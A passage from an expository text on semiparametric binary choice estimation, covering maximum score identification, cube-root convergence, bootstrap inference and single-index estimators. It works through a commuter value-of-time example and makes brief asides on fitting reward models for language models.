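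Logit was more accurate than maximum score when the spread of the choice errors was constant, even if those errors were not logistic. The typical estimation error of maximum score was then 1.2 to 2.0 times as large as that of logit, and it was 1.7 to 3.8 times as large in a design where the spread varied mildly. Manski and Thompson concluded that a researcher should worry more about an uneven spread than about the shape of the distribution. They suggested that anyone unsure about the spread run maximum score as a check, and discard the logit estimates if the two sets of estimates differ markedly. These experiments had only one feature besides the intercept and no more than 400 observations, so they are weak evidence about larger problems.

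### Which trades the data must contain

Each trade can be plotted as a point, with minutes saved on the horizontal axis and extra cost on the vertical axis. A value of time is a straight line through the origin, and most commuters drive if their trade lies below it. Two values of time give different predictions only for trades in the wedge between their lines. For $24 and $25 an hour, the wedge contains trades such as $4.90 for 12 minutes. If no trade in the wedge occurs, even unlimited data cannot distinguish the two values. Manski and Thompson state the general rule that choices distinguish the true b from another candidate only if the two indices have different signs with positive probability.

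Manski's 1985 conditions guarantee that this happens for every rival. One condition is that no feature is an exact weighted sum of the others. Suppose a toll road charges by the minute saved, at $16 an hour, so that commuters can save 15 minutes for $4 or 30 minutes for $8. All the points lie on one line through the origin. Most commuters drive at every point, and any value of time above $16 an hour fits. A logit would fail here too, because it could estimate only 15β₁ − 4β₂ from these trades.

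The other condition is specific to the median restriction. At least one feature that matters to the choice must vary continuously over the whole number line, whatever values the other features take. Cost could meet this condition if, for any given time saving, the extra cost of driving could be any number.

A gap in the range of prices can leave the value of time undetermined. Suppose the trades vary continuously from $5 to $10 and from $40 to $60 an hour, with none between $10 and $40. The majority drives at all the low prices and takes the bus at all the high ones. Any value of time from $10 to $40 explains these choices equally well. Manski and Thompson note that the same problem arises whenever the index stays away from zero, because a small change in the weights then leaves every sign unchanged.

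With more features, a price range that is too narrow may give only a bound on a feature's value. Suppose commuters would pay $16 to avoid walking to the bus stop in the rain, but driving never costs more than $10 extra and always saves at least 5 minutes. On rainy days, most commuters drive at every price in the data. If time is worth $24 an hour, the planner can work out only that staying dry is worth at least $8, because 5 minutes accounts for $2 of the $10. To find the actual value, the planner would need data with prices high enough that most people take the bus in the rain. An analyst using logit could estimate it from the existing data, because the assumed curve converts a 95% share and a 99% share into different utilities.

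Manski's conditions are sufficient but, in simple cases, stronger than necessary. When time and cost are the only variables, a continuous spread of prices around $24 an hour would be enough, though the planner doesn't know in advance which range to cover. In the simulations, maximum score stayed fairly precise until about 97.5% of the observations were on one side of the threshold.

### When features come in steps

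Bus fares come in fixed amounts, and surveys record age in years and education in grades. Even if prices were continuous in the population, any sample would contain a finite number of them. Rosen and Ura point out that the features in a finite sample can never satisfy Manski's condition. A range of weights will always fit the observed trades equally well, as with the six commuters.

Komarova (2009), in *Binary Choice Models with Discrete Regressors*, describes what remains when every feature is discrete. Each combination of features contributes one linear inequality, which depends on whether the majority drives. Suppose that on dry days most commuters pay $4 to save 15 minutes but refuse to pay $6 to save 10. In the rain, most pay $8 to save 10 minutes but refuse to pay $16 to save 25. Let v be the value of a minute and w the value of staying dry, both in dollars. Then

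15v > 4

10v < 6

10v + w > 8

25v + w < 16.

Komarova's procedure bounds v by eliminating the other unknown. Subtracting the third line from the fourth gives 15v < 8, so time is worth less than $32 an hour, which is tighter than the $36 from dry days alone. The first line implies that time is worth more than $16 an hour. Eliminating v instead shows that staying dry is worth between $2.67 and $9.33. These are the tightest possible bounds on each value separately, but some pairs within them are impossible. If time is worth $24 an hour, staying dry must be worth between $4 and $6. The pairs that satisfy all four inequalities form a triangle. With more features, the identified set is a many-sided solid (a convex polyhedron).

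Some economists don't find a range useful. Manski told Tamer that when he first presented bounds, for a problem with missing data, the econometrician Jerry Hausman objected, "You can't give the client the bound. The client needs a point." Over the years, Manski replied to critics that bounds are only the beginning. He would start with weak assumptions, then add stronger ones and show how far each narrows the range, so that readers can see which conclusions depend on which assumptions. The range of $16 to $32 an hour is already enough for a planner deciding whether to build a road that pays for itself if time is worth more than $12 an hour.

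Khan, Komarova and Nekipelov (2022) proved in *Sharp and Robust Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* that the maximum score estimator can fail to converge when features are discrete and some combination of them splits people exactly in half. Suppose the data contain only three trades, at $16, $24 and $36 an hour, and that the true shares of drivers are 73%, 50% and 27%. Someone who knew these shares would know that time is worth exactly $24, because only an index of zero gives an even split. In a sample, however, the middle share will usually be slightly above or below 50%. If it is above, maximum score returns the interval from $24 to $36, and if it is below, the interval from $16 to $24. More data brings the share closer to 50%, but it is still about equally likely to land on either side, so the estimate never settles on one interval.

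The remedy relies on $24 being an endpoint of both intervals. Khan, Komarova and Nekipelov (2026) prove a result about such points in the paper's later version, *Random Set Quantile Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models*. Under their conditions, the probability that the estimate contains a given point tends to one if the point is in the identified set or on its edge, and to at most one half otherwise. A researcher can therefore resample the data many times, compute the maximum score interval each time, and keep the values that appear in clearly more than half of the intervals, which in the example leaves $24.

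Horowitz and Lee assume that exact ties don't occur. They argue that an estimated share will hardly ever equal 50%, that it is difficult to decide which shares are close enough to count as ties, and that earlier results suggest exact ties add little in finite samples. Their argument is reasonable if the aim is only to avoid claiming too much. But the instability also arises when a share is merely close to 50%. If 52% of commuters prefer the car and the planner observes 400 of them, the sample majority will favour the bus about one time in five, and the estimate will then exclude the true value of time.

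### Finding the highest score

The score is a step function. A small change in the weights usually leaves every prediction unchanged, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and can't be used to find the maximum. The score can also have several peaks. If the commuter who faced the $20 price had taken the bus, the score would be five between $8 and $12, four between $12 and $16, and five again between $16 and $20.

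With two features, a computer can find the exact answer by sorting the prices and counting the correct predictions in each gap, as in the table above. Manski and Thompson extended this idea to more features. Their program fixes the length of b at 1 and searches along a circle through the current estimate. As b moves halfway round the circle, each person's prediction changes once, so the program can sort the points where predictions change and find the best arc. It moves to the midpoint of that arc and then searches in other directions until the score stops rising. Finally, it tries some random directions in case it stopped at a lower peak.

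Taking a midpoint gives a single number but adds no information. For the six commuters, the midpoint of the arc corresponds to $24.85 an hour if the program measures time in minutes and $24.00 if it measures time in hours.

Computing the maximum score estimate is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Newer programs give each observation a variable that equals one or zero depending on the prediction, then use a mixed integer programming solver, which handles variables restricted to whole numbers. Horowitz and Lee report that studies using this approach have typically stayed at around 1,000 observations and a few parameters. Manski told Tamer that semiparametric methods as a whole had influenced empirical practice very little, and blamed econometricians who wrote mainly for each other, though the difficulty of computing the estimates probably contributed too.

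Horowitz and Lee avoid the search when features are discrete. They work out which option the majority chooses at each combination of features, then use the resulting inequalities as the constraints of a linear program, which standard software solves quickly even when it is large. For any weighted sum of the coefficients, one program finds the smallest possible value and another finds the largest. The sum can be the index of a trade that nobody has yet faced. In the rain example, the index for paying $10 to save 20 minutes on a wet day is 20v + w − 10. It lies between 0.67 and 4.67 dollars, so most commuters would drive. At a price of $12, it lies between −1.33 and 2.67 dollars, so the majority could go either way. Horowitz and Lee recommend declining to predict in such cases, or randomising if a prediction is required, and give conditions under which these rules minimise the worst-case regret.

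This approach requires enough people at each combination of features to establish what the majority prefers. Developers of reward models often have only one judgement for each pair of responses, so they would have to fit the individual choices instead. They may also have too many features. LLaMA 7B has 4,096, so some set of weights can predict any 4,096 comparisons perfectly, even if the annotators answered at random, as long as none of the feature differences is a weighted sum of the others. A perfect score on a dataset of that size would therefore not be evidence that the weights are right.

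## Why maximum score estimates converge slowly

When there are far more commuters than features, the maximum score estimate approaches the true value of time, but slowly. If commuters choose independently of each other, the typical estimation error shrinks like n^(−1/3), where n is the number of commuters, so halving the error takes eight times as many commuters. A logit with the right link converges at the usual root-n rate, n^(−1/2), so halving its error takes only four times as many. Smoothing the score brings the rate closer to root-n, but no estimator can reach root-n if the only assumption about the errors is that their median is zero.

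### How noise hides a small error

Suppose driving saves every commuter 15 minutes, at a price spread evenly between $4 and $44 per hour saved. With the earlier weights and logistic errors, half of commuters drive when the price is $24, and that share falls by about 3 percentage points for each dollar above $24.

A candidate value of $25 makes the same predictions as the true value of $24 except for commuters who face prices between the two. In a sample of 1,000, there are about 25 of them. They are almost evenly split between car and bus, so predicting the car for them instead of the bus lowers the candidate's score by less than one point on average. But their choices vary like 25 coin tosses, which typically moves the difference in scores by 5 points either way, so the true value will often score lower than the candidate.

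| Value of time tried | Predictions that change | Points lost on average | Typical noise, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 25 | 0.8 | 5 |
| $26 | 50 | 3 | 7 |
| $28 | 100 | 12 | 10 |
| $32 | 200 | 48 | 14 |

The loss overtakes the noise between $26 and $28, which is roughly how far off the estimate will be. To see how that distance depends on the sample size, let d be the gap between the candidate and the true value. The share of commuters whose predictions change is proportional to d. The average loss on each of them is also proportional to d, because majorities are larger further from the dividing line. The loss per commuter in the sample is therefore proportional to d². The noise comes from about nd choices, each worth one point either way, so it is about √(nd) points in total, or √(d/n) per commuter. Setting the two equal gives

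d² = √(d/n), so d = n^(−1/3).

The size of d also depends on two constants. Let f be the share of commuters per dollar of price near the true value, and let g be the fall per dollar in the share who drive. The loss is then gfd² and the noise is √(fd/n), and they are equal when d = (g²fn)^(−1/3). Here f is 0.025 and g is 0.031, so d is $3.45 for 1,000 commuters. If the choice errors were five times as spread out, g would be a fifth as large and d would be almost three times as large.

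With more features, the dividing lines become planes, but the share of observations between two planes is still proportional to the distance between the weights, so the exponent in the convergence rate stays the same. Maximum score converges slowly because a small change in the weights changes the score by a full point for a few commuters and not at all for the rest. In a logit, the same change alters every commuter's contribution to the log-likelihood by an amount proportional to the size of the change, d, so the noise is only about d/√n. Setting d² equal to d/√n gives the root-n rate.

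### The distribution of the estimates

Kim and Pollard (1990), in *Cube Root Asymptotics*, proved the cube-root rate and derived the estimates' large-sample distribution. They magnified distances from the true weights by n^(1/3) and differences in the average score by n^(2/3). At this scale, the score looks like the sum of a downward-opening parabola, which is the average drop in score away from the true weights, and a random path with normally distributed values. The position of the sum's highest point is the estimation error, magnified by n^(1/3).

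If only one coefficient is unknown, such as the value of time, the random path is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, running in both directions from the true value. The position of the highest point then follows a scaled version of the Chernoff distribution, which is symmetric and bell-shaped but not normal. In the commuter example, about 95% of estimates from samples of 1,000 would fall within $3.44 of the true $24. *Continuity of the Distribution Function of the argmax of a Gaussian Process* (Cattaneo, Cox and colleagues, 2025) gives the formulas for any number of features. The parabola and the noise depend only on how common people at the dividing plane are and how likely their errors are to be close to zero. A survey that mostly recruits commuters with an obvious choice therefore adds little precision.

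The cube-root rate applies when at least one feature varies continuously. Blevins (2015), in *Non-Standard Rates of Convergence of Criterion-Function-Based Set Estimators for Binary Response Models*, studied an estimator that keeps every set of weights whose score is close enough to the highest. When all features are discrete, it converges to the identified set arbitrarily fast. Weights outside that set mispredict the majority's choice at some combination of features that a fixed share of people face, so their expected score stays at least a fixed amount below the maximum, no matter how close they are to the set. If 73% of commuters accept a trade, the chance that most of a sample refuse it is about 1 in 145 with 25 commuters and less than one in a million with 100. But the identified set is usually still a range of weights, however large the sample.

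Dependence between observations also changes the rate. Comparisons in a reward-learning dataset may share an annotator, a prompt and a day of collection. Chiang and Rafi (2026) show in *Gaussian Approximation for Maximum Score and Non-Smooth M-Estimators with Multiway Dependence* that when clusters overlap in this way, maximum score estimates can be normally distributed and converge at a root-n rate, but n is then the number of clusters in the smallest grouping. If 50 annotators judge 50 prompts on each of 50 days, the dataset has 125,000 comparisons, but the error is on the order of 1/√50, or about 1/7. If the comparisons were independent, it would be on the order of 1/∛125,000, or 1/50. The normal distribution makes confidence intervals easier to compute, but the estimates are less precise than the size of the dataset suggests.

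### Smoothing the score

Horowitz (1992), in *A Smoothed Maximum Score Estimator for the Binary Response Model*, replaced the abrupt change in each prediction with a gradual one. The smoothed estimator maximises

Σ (2Y − 1)·K(x′b/w),

where K is a smooth curve that goes from 0 to 1 and w is a bandwidth that the researcher chooses. If K were a step at zero, this would rank candidates exactly as maximum score does. With smoothing, commuters whose index is far from zero count as before, and those within about w of zero count in part.

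A small change d in the weights now affects a share of commuters proportional to w, and changes each one's contribution by about d/w. The noise is therefore about (d/w)·√(w/n), or d/√(nw). It equals d² when d is about 1/√(nw), which is the size of the error. A wider band reduces the noise because more commuters contribute.

It also means more bias. Smoothing mixes commuters from both sides of the dividing line, and if the two sides aren't mirror images, the peak of the score moves. When choice probabilities and features vary smoothly enough near the line, a suitable K keeps this bias to about w^h, where h is a whole number that measures the smoothness and must be at least 2. The best bandwidth makes the bias and the noise equal:

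w^h = 1/√(nw), so w = n^(−1/(2h+1)), and the error is n^(−h/(2h+1)).

With h = 2, the estimation error shrinks like n^(−2/5), and with h = 4 like n^(−4/9). As h increases, the rate approaches n^(−1/2) but never reaches it. Horowitz's estimator still allows the spread of the choice errors to depend on the features in an unknown way. It is also approximately normal in large samples, which makes standard errors and confidence intervals much easier to obtain.

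The disadvantage is that the planner has to choose a bandwidth and trust the smoothness assumption. Patra, Seijo and Sen (2018) point out in *A consistent bootstrap procedure for the maximum score estimator* that the smoothing bias can be hard to deal with, and cite earlier work showing that the standard corrections are ineffective when the spread of the errors varies or their distribution has several peaks. This is a serious limitation because an uneven spread is the main reason to prefer maximum score to a logit.

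### Why no estimator reaches the root-n rate

Changing the objective function would not solve the problem. *Asymptotic efficiency in semi-parametric models with censoring* (Chamberlain, 1986) examines how much information choices carry about the weights when the error distribution is unknown. Fisher information measures how sharply the probabilities of the data change with the weights, and its inverse is a lower bound on the variance of a root-n estimator. Chamberlain minimised this information over all smooth ways of varying the error distribution together with the weights. If the median restriction is the only restriction on the errors, the minimum is zero. The lower bound on the variance is then infinite, so no root-n estimator can behave stably under small changes in the true weights and error distribution.

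A rough calculation shows why the estimates converge slowly. Suppose the true value of time is $24, and compare it with a rival value that is higher by d. At prices between the two, slightly fewer than half of commuters drive, but the rival value implies that at least half do. Because the distribution of choice errors is unknown, it can be chosen so that the rival value predicts a share of exactly half at those prices and the true share at every other price. The predicted probabilities are then wrong only for a fraction of commuters proportional to d, and by an amount proportional to d. The evidence one choice provides against a slightly wrong probability is proportional to the square of the error in that probability, so the average evidence per commuter is roughly proportional to d × d² = d³. A sample of n commuters can rule out the rival value only if nd³ is large, which requires d to be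 larger than about n^(−1/3).

In a logit, changing the value of time by a small amount d changes the choice probabilities at every price. The evidence per commuter is then roughly proportional to d², which leads to the root-n rate. Fisher information is in effect the limit of this evidence divided by d² as d approaches zero. Under the median restriction, that ratio is proportional to d, so the Fisher information is zero.

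A rival value is harder to defend if the share who drive must vary smoothly with price, because a defender can't alter the assumed share between $24 and the rival value without also altering it nearby. A change of height d must spread over a width of at least about d^(1/h), so the evidence per commuter rises to d^(2+1/h), and the smallest detectable d becomes n^(−h/(2h+1)). The smoothed estimator converges at this rate. Horowitz (1993), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence of Parameter Estimators in the Binary Response Model*, proved that no estimator does better under the same assumptions. The proof compares estimators by their worst-case performance, so an estimator doesn't count as better if it does exceptionally well for a few true values but badly for others close by.

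Faster convergence therefore requires stronger assumptions about the errors or the features. Single-index estimators can reach the root-n rate if the errors are independent of the features, and Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Root-n Asymptotically Normal Maximum Score Estimation*, reach it under related conditions with a smooth substitute for the score. Under independence, Cosslett (1987), in *Efficiency Bounds for Distribution-Free Estimators*, derived a lower bound on the variance of estimates of the feature weights, but found that no regular estimator exists for an intercept defined by a zero median. A planner could then estimate the value of a minute at the root-n rate, but not the pleasure of driving for its own sake, which is part of the intercept.

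### What the rates cost in data

If the error shrinks like n^(−a), dividing it by k takes k^(1/a) times as much data.

| Error shrinks like | Data needed to halve it | Data needed to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| n^(−1/2), correct logit | 4 times | 100 times |
| n^(−4/9), smoothed score with h = 4 | 4.8 times | 178 times |
| n^(−2/5), smoothed score with h = 2 | 5.7 times | 316 times |
| n^(−1/3), maximum score | 8 times | 1,000 times |

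In the commuter example, a correct logit with 1,000 commuters would put 95% of its estimates within $1.20 of the true value. Maximum score would need about 23,000 commuters to do as well. To narrow that margin to $0.12, the logit would need 100,000 commuters and maximum score about 23 million.

This difference can be hard to see in small simulations. Manski and Thompson's ratios of 1.2 to 2.0, for choice errors with a constant spread, came from samples of at most 400 observations. If one estimator's error shrinks at the cube-root rate and another's at the root-n rate, the ratio of the first to the second grows like n^(1/6), so ratios of 1.2 to 2.0 at 400 observations would become roughly 4 to 6 at 400,000.

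These figures favour the logit because they are calculated as if its link were right. With the wrong link, the logit can converge at the root-n rate to the wrong value of time, in which case the maximum score estimate will be closer to the truth beyond some sample size. The planner can't work out that sample size without knowing how wrong the link is.

### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails

A planner also needs to know how far off an estimate might be. The large-sample formula depends on f and g, which are hard to estimate. In such cases, researchers usually use the bootstrap. They draw n commuters from the sample with replacement, recompute the estimate, repeat this many times, and use the spread of the estimates as a measure of uncertainty.

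The bootstrap gives the wrong spread for maximum score estimates, however large the sample. In the population, the average score falls along a smooth parabola as the parameter moves away from its true value. The bootstrap replaces the population with the original sample, whose average score is a jagged step function. The jaggedness still matters in large samples because the estimate lies at a distance from the true value where the sampling noise is as large as the parabola's drop. Resampling reproduces that noise correctly but adds it to the step function instead of the parabola.

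In *Bootstrap-Based Inference for Cube Root Consistent Estimators*, Cattaneo, Jansson and Nagasawa (2017) argue informally that the bootstrap works only when estimates are normally distributed in large samples, whatever their rate of convergence. They call the slow rate "a bit of a 'red herring'" in explaining why the bootstrap fails for maximum score estimates. Researchers can use the bootstrap with Horowitz's smoothed estimator because its estimates are normally distributed in large samples.

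The simplest fix is to draw smaller samples. In subsampling, the researcher draws m commuters without replacement, with m much smaller than n, and multiplies the spread of the estimates by (m/n)^(1/3). The m-out-of-n bootstrap does the same with replacement. Estimates from small samples vary over a wider range, and over that range the jaggedness of the full sample's score is small compared with the noise from resampling. Both methods are valid in large samples, but Patra and colleagues warn that the results vary greatly with m and that a good m is hard to choose.

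Patra and colleagues propose smoothing the data instead. They estimate a smooth distribution of the features and a smooth curve for the choice probabilities, then draw artificial commuters from both. This replaces the jagged curve with a smooth one, and it outperformed the other bootstrap methods in their simulations. But it requires estimating the choice probability at every combination of features, which becomes difficult when there are many features.

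Cattaneo, Jansson and Nagasawa (2020), in *Bootstrap-Based Inference for Cube Root Asymptotics*, keep ordinary resampling but correct the function being maximized. For each resample, they take its average score, subtract the original sample's average score, add a parabola that peaks at the original estimate, and find the maximum of the result. The researcher has to estimate only the parabola's curvature, using either numerical differences in the score or the second derivative of Horowitz's smoothed score.

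The simulations tested the method on samples of 1,000 with two features, fixing one coefficient at 1 and estimating the other, whose true value was also 1. The table gives the results for logistic errors. The intervals were meant to contain the true value 95% of the time.

| Method | Contained the true value | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bootstrap | 62.5% | 0.47 |
| Resamples of 32 | 99.7% | 1.70 |
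| Resamples of 100 | 97.8% | 1.19 |
| Resamples of 252 | 89.9% | 0.82 |
| Corrected curve, curvature from smoothed score | 94.0% | 0.51 |
| Corrected curve, curvature from numerical differences | 87.6% | 0.41 |

The ordinary bootstrap's intervals missed the true value more than a third of the time. The corrected bootstrap's intervals contained it close to 95% of the time when curvature was estimated from the smoothed score, and they were much shorter than the intervals from small resamples. The corrected bootstrap did worse when curvature was estimated with numerical differences, which shows that the curvature estimate matters. Cattaneo and colleagues suspect that 1,000 observations are too few for the numerical-difference version.

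### Confidence intervals without large-sample theory

Rosen and Ura avoid these approximations. Their method uses the fact that any proposed value of time implies which option each commuter should choose at least half the time. Suppose the proposed value is $30 an hour, and 40 commuters in the sample face prices between $24 and $30. If the proposal is right, each of them drives with probability at least one half. If only 12 drive, that is evidence against the proposal, because 40 fair coin flips produce 12 or fewer heads less than 1% of the time.

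The test uses the strongest contradiction of this kind among all groups of commuters that some rival set of weights would classify differently. Searching many groups makes a large discrepancy more likely to arise by chance, so the critical value must be higher than it would be for a single group. The researcher finds it by simulating a fair coin flip for each person in the sample many times and recording the largest discrepancy each time. The confidence set consists of all weights that the test doesn't reject. It contains the true weights with at least the stated probability in a sample of any size, even if the features are discrete and the weights only partially identified. The method needs no bandwidth, but it assumes that the signs of different people's errors are independent given everyone's features.

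For the six commuters whose choices gave a maximum score estimate of $20 to $30, a 95% confidence set of this kind contains every positive value of time. Even the strongest evidence against an extreme value, such as two commuters refusing $30 and $36 when the proposed value is $40, would occur a quarter of the time if each commuter chose by flipping a fair coin.

The search is easy with two features but grows quickly with more. A set of weights can divide 100 people in at most 200 distinct ways with two features and about 7.9 million with five. Rosen and Ura used 100 observations and two features in their simulations. They point to algorithms from computational geometry for larger problems, but a reward model with thousands of features is far larger than the cases they tested.

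## Single-index estimators under errors independent of the options

Maximum score converges slowly because it gets information only from trades that split commuters almost evenly. On a route where 90% drive, it uses the fact that the majority prefers the car but not the size of that majority. The planner can also use the size under the stronger assumption that the errors have the same distribution, of whatever shape, on every route. One link function then turns the index into a choice probability on every route, so any two trades that attract the same share of drivers must have the same index, whether that share is 50%, 73% or 98%.

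In the earlier rain example, staying dry was worth $16, but driving never cost more than $10 extra, so a zero median implied only that staying dry was worth at least $8. Now suppose 98.2% drive on a rainy day when driving saves 5 minutes for $10, and the same share drive on a dry day when it saves 30 minutes for $4. With a common link, the two trades are equally attractive, so staying dry must be worth $6 plus 25 minutes, or $16 if time is worth $24 an hour.

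But lopsided shares are less informative than even ones. With logistic errors and a known value of time, measuring the $16 to within a dollar (two standard errors) would take about 1,800 commuters on each of those two routes, but about 130 on each if the shares were near 50%.

Ahn, Ichimura and colleagues (2015), in *Simple Estimators for Invertible Index Models*, build an estimator directly on such matches. They first estimate the choice probability at each combination of features, then choose the weights so that pairs with nearly equal probabilities have nearly equal indices. The second step needs no search over candidate weights, but the first is hard when there are many features. Most single-index estimators instead start from a candidate set of weights and measure how well a single link could explain the choices.

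### Ordering commuters by their index

Take five commuters, each of whom can save time by paying more to drive.

| Commuter | Minutes saved | Extra cost | Price per hour saved | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 32 | $9 | $16.88 | Car |
| Ben | 12 | $1 | $5.00 | Car |
| Cleo | 18 | $5 | $16.67 | Car |
| Dan | 20 | $5 | $15.00 | Bus |
| Eve | 16 | $5 | $18.75 | Bus |

Every price is below $24 an hour, so most people would drive in each of the five trades. Even with unlimited data on these trades, a planner who assumed only a zero median could learn just that time is worth more than $18.75 an hour. A planner who assumed a common link could find the exact value. Ana's and Ben's trades both have an index of 1.9, so 87% of commuters would accept each. Ana's extra 20 minutes must therefore be worth the extra $8, which is $24 an hour.

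With only one choice per trade, the planner has to work from the order of the commuters' indices. Cosslett (1983), in *Distribution-Free Maximum Likelihood Estimator of the Binary Choice Model*, kept maximum likelihood but let the link be any curve that never falls. For each candidate, the method sorts commuters by index, finds the link that makes their choices most probable, and records that probability. At $24 an hour, the order from lowest to highest is Eve, Cleo, Dan, and then Ana and Ben together. The link can give Eve a 0% chance of driving and Ana and Ben a 100% chance. But Cleo drove and Dan, whose index is higher, took the bus, so the best non-falling link gives each of them a 50% chance of driving. The probability of the choices is then ½ × ½ = ¼.

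At $45 an hour the order is Eve, Ben, Cleo, Dan, Ana. Dan now ranks above two drivers, so the best link gives Ben, Cleo and Dan a two-thirds chance each. The probability falls to ⅔ × ⅔ × ⅓ = 4/27. Cosslett proved that the candidate with the highest probability converges to the true weights and the fitted link to the true link.

Han (1987), in *Non-parametric analysis of a generalized regression model*, proposed an estimator that doesn't fit a link at all. Maximum rank correlation takes every pair consisting of one driver and one bus rider and counts the pairs in which the driver has the higher index:

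R(b) = Σ 1(Yᵢ > Yⱼ)·1(xᵢ′b > xⱼ′b),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of commuters. The five commuters form six such pairs. Ana saves 12 more minutes than Dan for $4 more, so Ana has the higher index if time is worth more than $20 an hour. Ben saves 8 fewer minutes than Dan for $4 less, so Ben has the higher index if time is worth less than $30. Comparing Ana and Ben with Eve gives limits of $15 and $60. Cleo always ranks above Eve and below Dan, since all three face the same price.

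| Value of time, per hour | Pairs in the right order | Probability under the best link |
|---|---|---|
| Below $15 | 3 | 1/16 |
| $15 to $20 | 4 | 4/27 |
| $20 to $30 | 5 | 1/4 |
| $30 to $60 | 4 | 4/27 |
| Above $60 | 3 | 1/16 |

Both methods estimate the value of time at $20 to $30. Maximum score would give $16.88 to $18.75, because it can fit Eve's refusal only with a value of time below the price she faced.

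In a large sample, the true weights put the most pairs in the right order. Suppose one commuter drives with probability p and another with a smaller probability q. The chance that only the first drives is p(1 − q), and the chance that only the second drives is q(1 − p). The difference is p − q, which is positive, so ranking the first commuter higher is right more often. This argument holds for any link that rises with the index and is the same for both commuters, even if the median error isn't zero.

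### Why comparing pairs restores the root-n rate

The number of correctly ordered pairs is a step function, like the maximum score objective. Even so, Sherman (1993), in *The Limiting Distribution of the Maximum Rank Correlation Estimator*, proved that Han's estimator converges at the root-n rate and is normally distributed in large samples.

Han's method uses every commuter's index as a threshold for all the others, whereas maximum score has a single threshold at zero. If the weights change by a small amount d, each commuter changes places in the ranking by index with a fraction of the others proportional to d, so the average contribution of the pairs that include that commuter changes by about d. A sample of n such changes has noise of about d/√n, as in a logit, so the error is again about 1/√n.

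Some noise is specific to pairs of commuters and doesn't average out commuter by commuter. Sherman's proof separates this noise from the main noise and shows that it is negligible in large samples. Its size is about √d/n, because there are roughly n² pairs and a fraction d of them change order. When d is 1/√n, the pair-specific noise is about n^(−5/4), while the loss and the main noise are both about 1/n. With 10,000 commuters, the pair-specific noise is therefore on the order of a tenth of the main noise, and the ratio keeps falling as the sample grows.

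Averaging over thresholds helps only if all of them point to the same weights. A common link guarantees that they do.

### Estimating the link from nearby commuters

Ichimura (1991), in *Semiparametric Least Squares (SLS) and Weighted SLS Estimation of Single-Index Models*, replaced the ordering with local averages. For a candidate b, the method predicts each commuter's choice from the choices of others with a similar index:

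Ĝᵢ(b) = Σ H((xⱼ′b − xᵢ′b)/w)·Yⱼ / Σ H((xⱼ′b − xᵢ′b)/w),

where both sums run over every commuter j except i. The weighting function H is largest at zero and falls away on both sides, and the bandwidth w determines how close another commuter's index must be to count. Leaving out commuter i prevents the method from using a choice to predict itself. The estimate is the b that minimises Σ(Yᵢ − Ĝᵢ(b))².

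With the true weights, everyone who has the same index drives with the same probability, so the only prediction error is unavoidable noise. Wrong weights can give the same index to commuters who drive with different probabilities. For example, weights that value time at $36 an hour give the same index to saving 15 minutes for $4 and saving 30 minutes for $13, but 73% of commuters accept the first trade and 38% accept the second. If the two trades are equally common, a method that treats them as identical predicts 55% for both, and the average squared error rises from 0.216 to 0.247.

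Ichimura's method needs only index sufficiency, so the spread of the errors can vary with the index and the link doesn't have to rise. As in Manski's result, the choices then don't reveal the sign of the weights. Ichimura also shows that a wrong candidate can fit perfectly if it never groups different trades together. When all features are discrete, many candidates give every trade its own index, so each trade can have its own choice probability. The same thing happens if a candidate makes staying dry worth so much that every rainy trade has a higher index than every dry one. Requiring the link to rise would rule out this candidate whenever some dry trade attracts more drivers than some rainy one.

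Klein and Spady (1993), in *An Efficient Semiparametric Estimator for Binary Response Models*, put the same kind of local average into the likelihood instead. Their estimator maximises

Σ [Yᵢ log Ĝᵢ(b) + (1 − Yᵢ) log(1 − Ĝᵢ(b))],

leaving out observations for which the local average is unreliable. This is the logit's objective with an estimated link in place of the logistic one. A curve estimated from the data converges more slowly than root-n, so it may seem surprising that the weights don't. Kallus, who adapts the method to language models, explains that errors in the estimated link affect the weights only through their squares. An error that is small but shrinks slowly therefore does little damage.

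The weights can also be estimated from slopes. With logistic errors, where 50% drive, one more minute saved raises the share who drive by 5 percentage points and one more dollar lowers it by 12.5. Where 73% drive, the figures are 3.9 and 9.8. The ratio is 40 cents a minute in both places because the steepness of the link cancels. *Semiparametric estimation of index coefficients* therefore recovers the weights, up to scale, from a weighted average of the slopes. This avoids a search over candidate weights, but slopes exist only for features that vary continuously.

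### What a free link costs in precision

When the errors are independent of the features, the lower bound that Cosslett (1987) derived for the variance of the estimated weights depends on the average, over all commuters, of

G′(u)² / (G(u)(1 − G(u))) × Var(x | u),

where u is the commuter's index, G′ is the slope of the link, and Var(x | u) measures how much time and cost vary among commuters who share that index. The larger this average, the more precise an estimate can be. In a logit, differences between commuters with different indices also help to estimate the weights, but here those differences go into learning the link.

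In the last section's example, every commuter saved 15 minutes. The index then determines the price exactly, so Var(x | u) is zero and no single-index estimator can recover the value of time. Maximum score can, because when the median error is zero, commuters split evenly at the price that equals the value of 15 minutes. So the median restriction can add information even when errors are independent of the options.

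At the other extreme, Cosslett found that not knowing the link doesn't reduce the precision achievable in large samples if the features are jointly normal. Average time and average cost then change along a straight line as the index rises. A logit with an unknown intercept and scale can't use variation along that line to estimate the value of time either, so it has no advantage. According to Ahn and colleagues, the bound for two options is the same whether the errors are fully independent of the features or depend on them through the index. Knowing that the link rises can therefore rule out wrong candidates, but it doesn't lower the bound.

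Klein and Spady's estimator reaches the bound. In simulations, they reported "only modest efficiency losses" compared with maximum likelihood under a known distribution. Ichimura's simulations allow a comparison of several estimators. They used two features, fixing one coefficient at 1 and estimating the other, whose true value was −2. The table gives the root mean square error when the features followed an exponential distribution.

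| Estimator | Normal errors | Symmetric errors with heavy tails | Skewed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probit | 0.35 | 0.72 | 1.24 |
| Ichimura's least squares | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Maximum rank correlation | 0.43 | 0.71 | 1.32 |
| Cosslett's likelihood, smoothed | 0.53 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Maximum score | 1.29 | 1.87 | 1.64 |

When the probit link was correct, rank correlation's error was about a quarter larger than probit's, and least squares' error was about half larger. With skewed errors, least squares was much more accurate than probit, but rank correlation was slightly less accurate than probit, even though it assumes nothing about the shape of the error distribution. Ichimura took the results for every estimator except least squares from an earlier study by Cosslett. Cosslett's search began within 0.5 of the true coefficient, while the search for least squares ran from −50 to 50, so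 the comparison probably understates how well least squares does.

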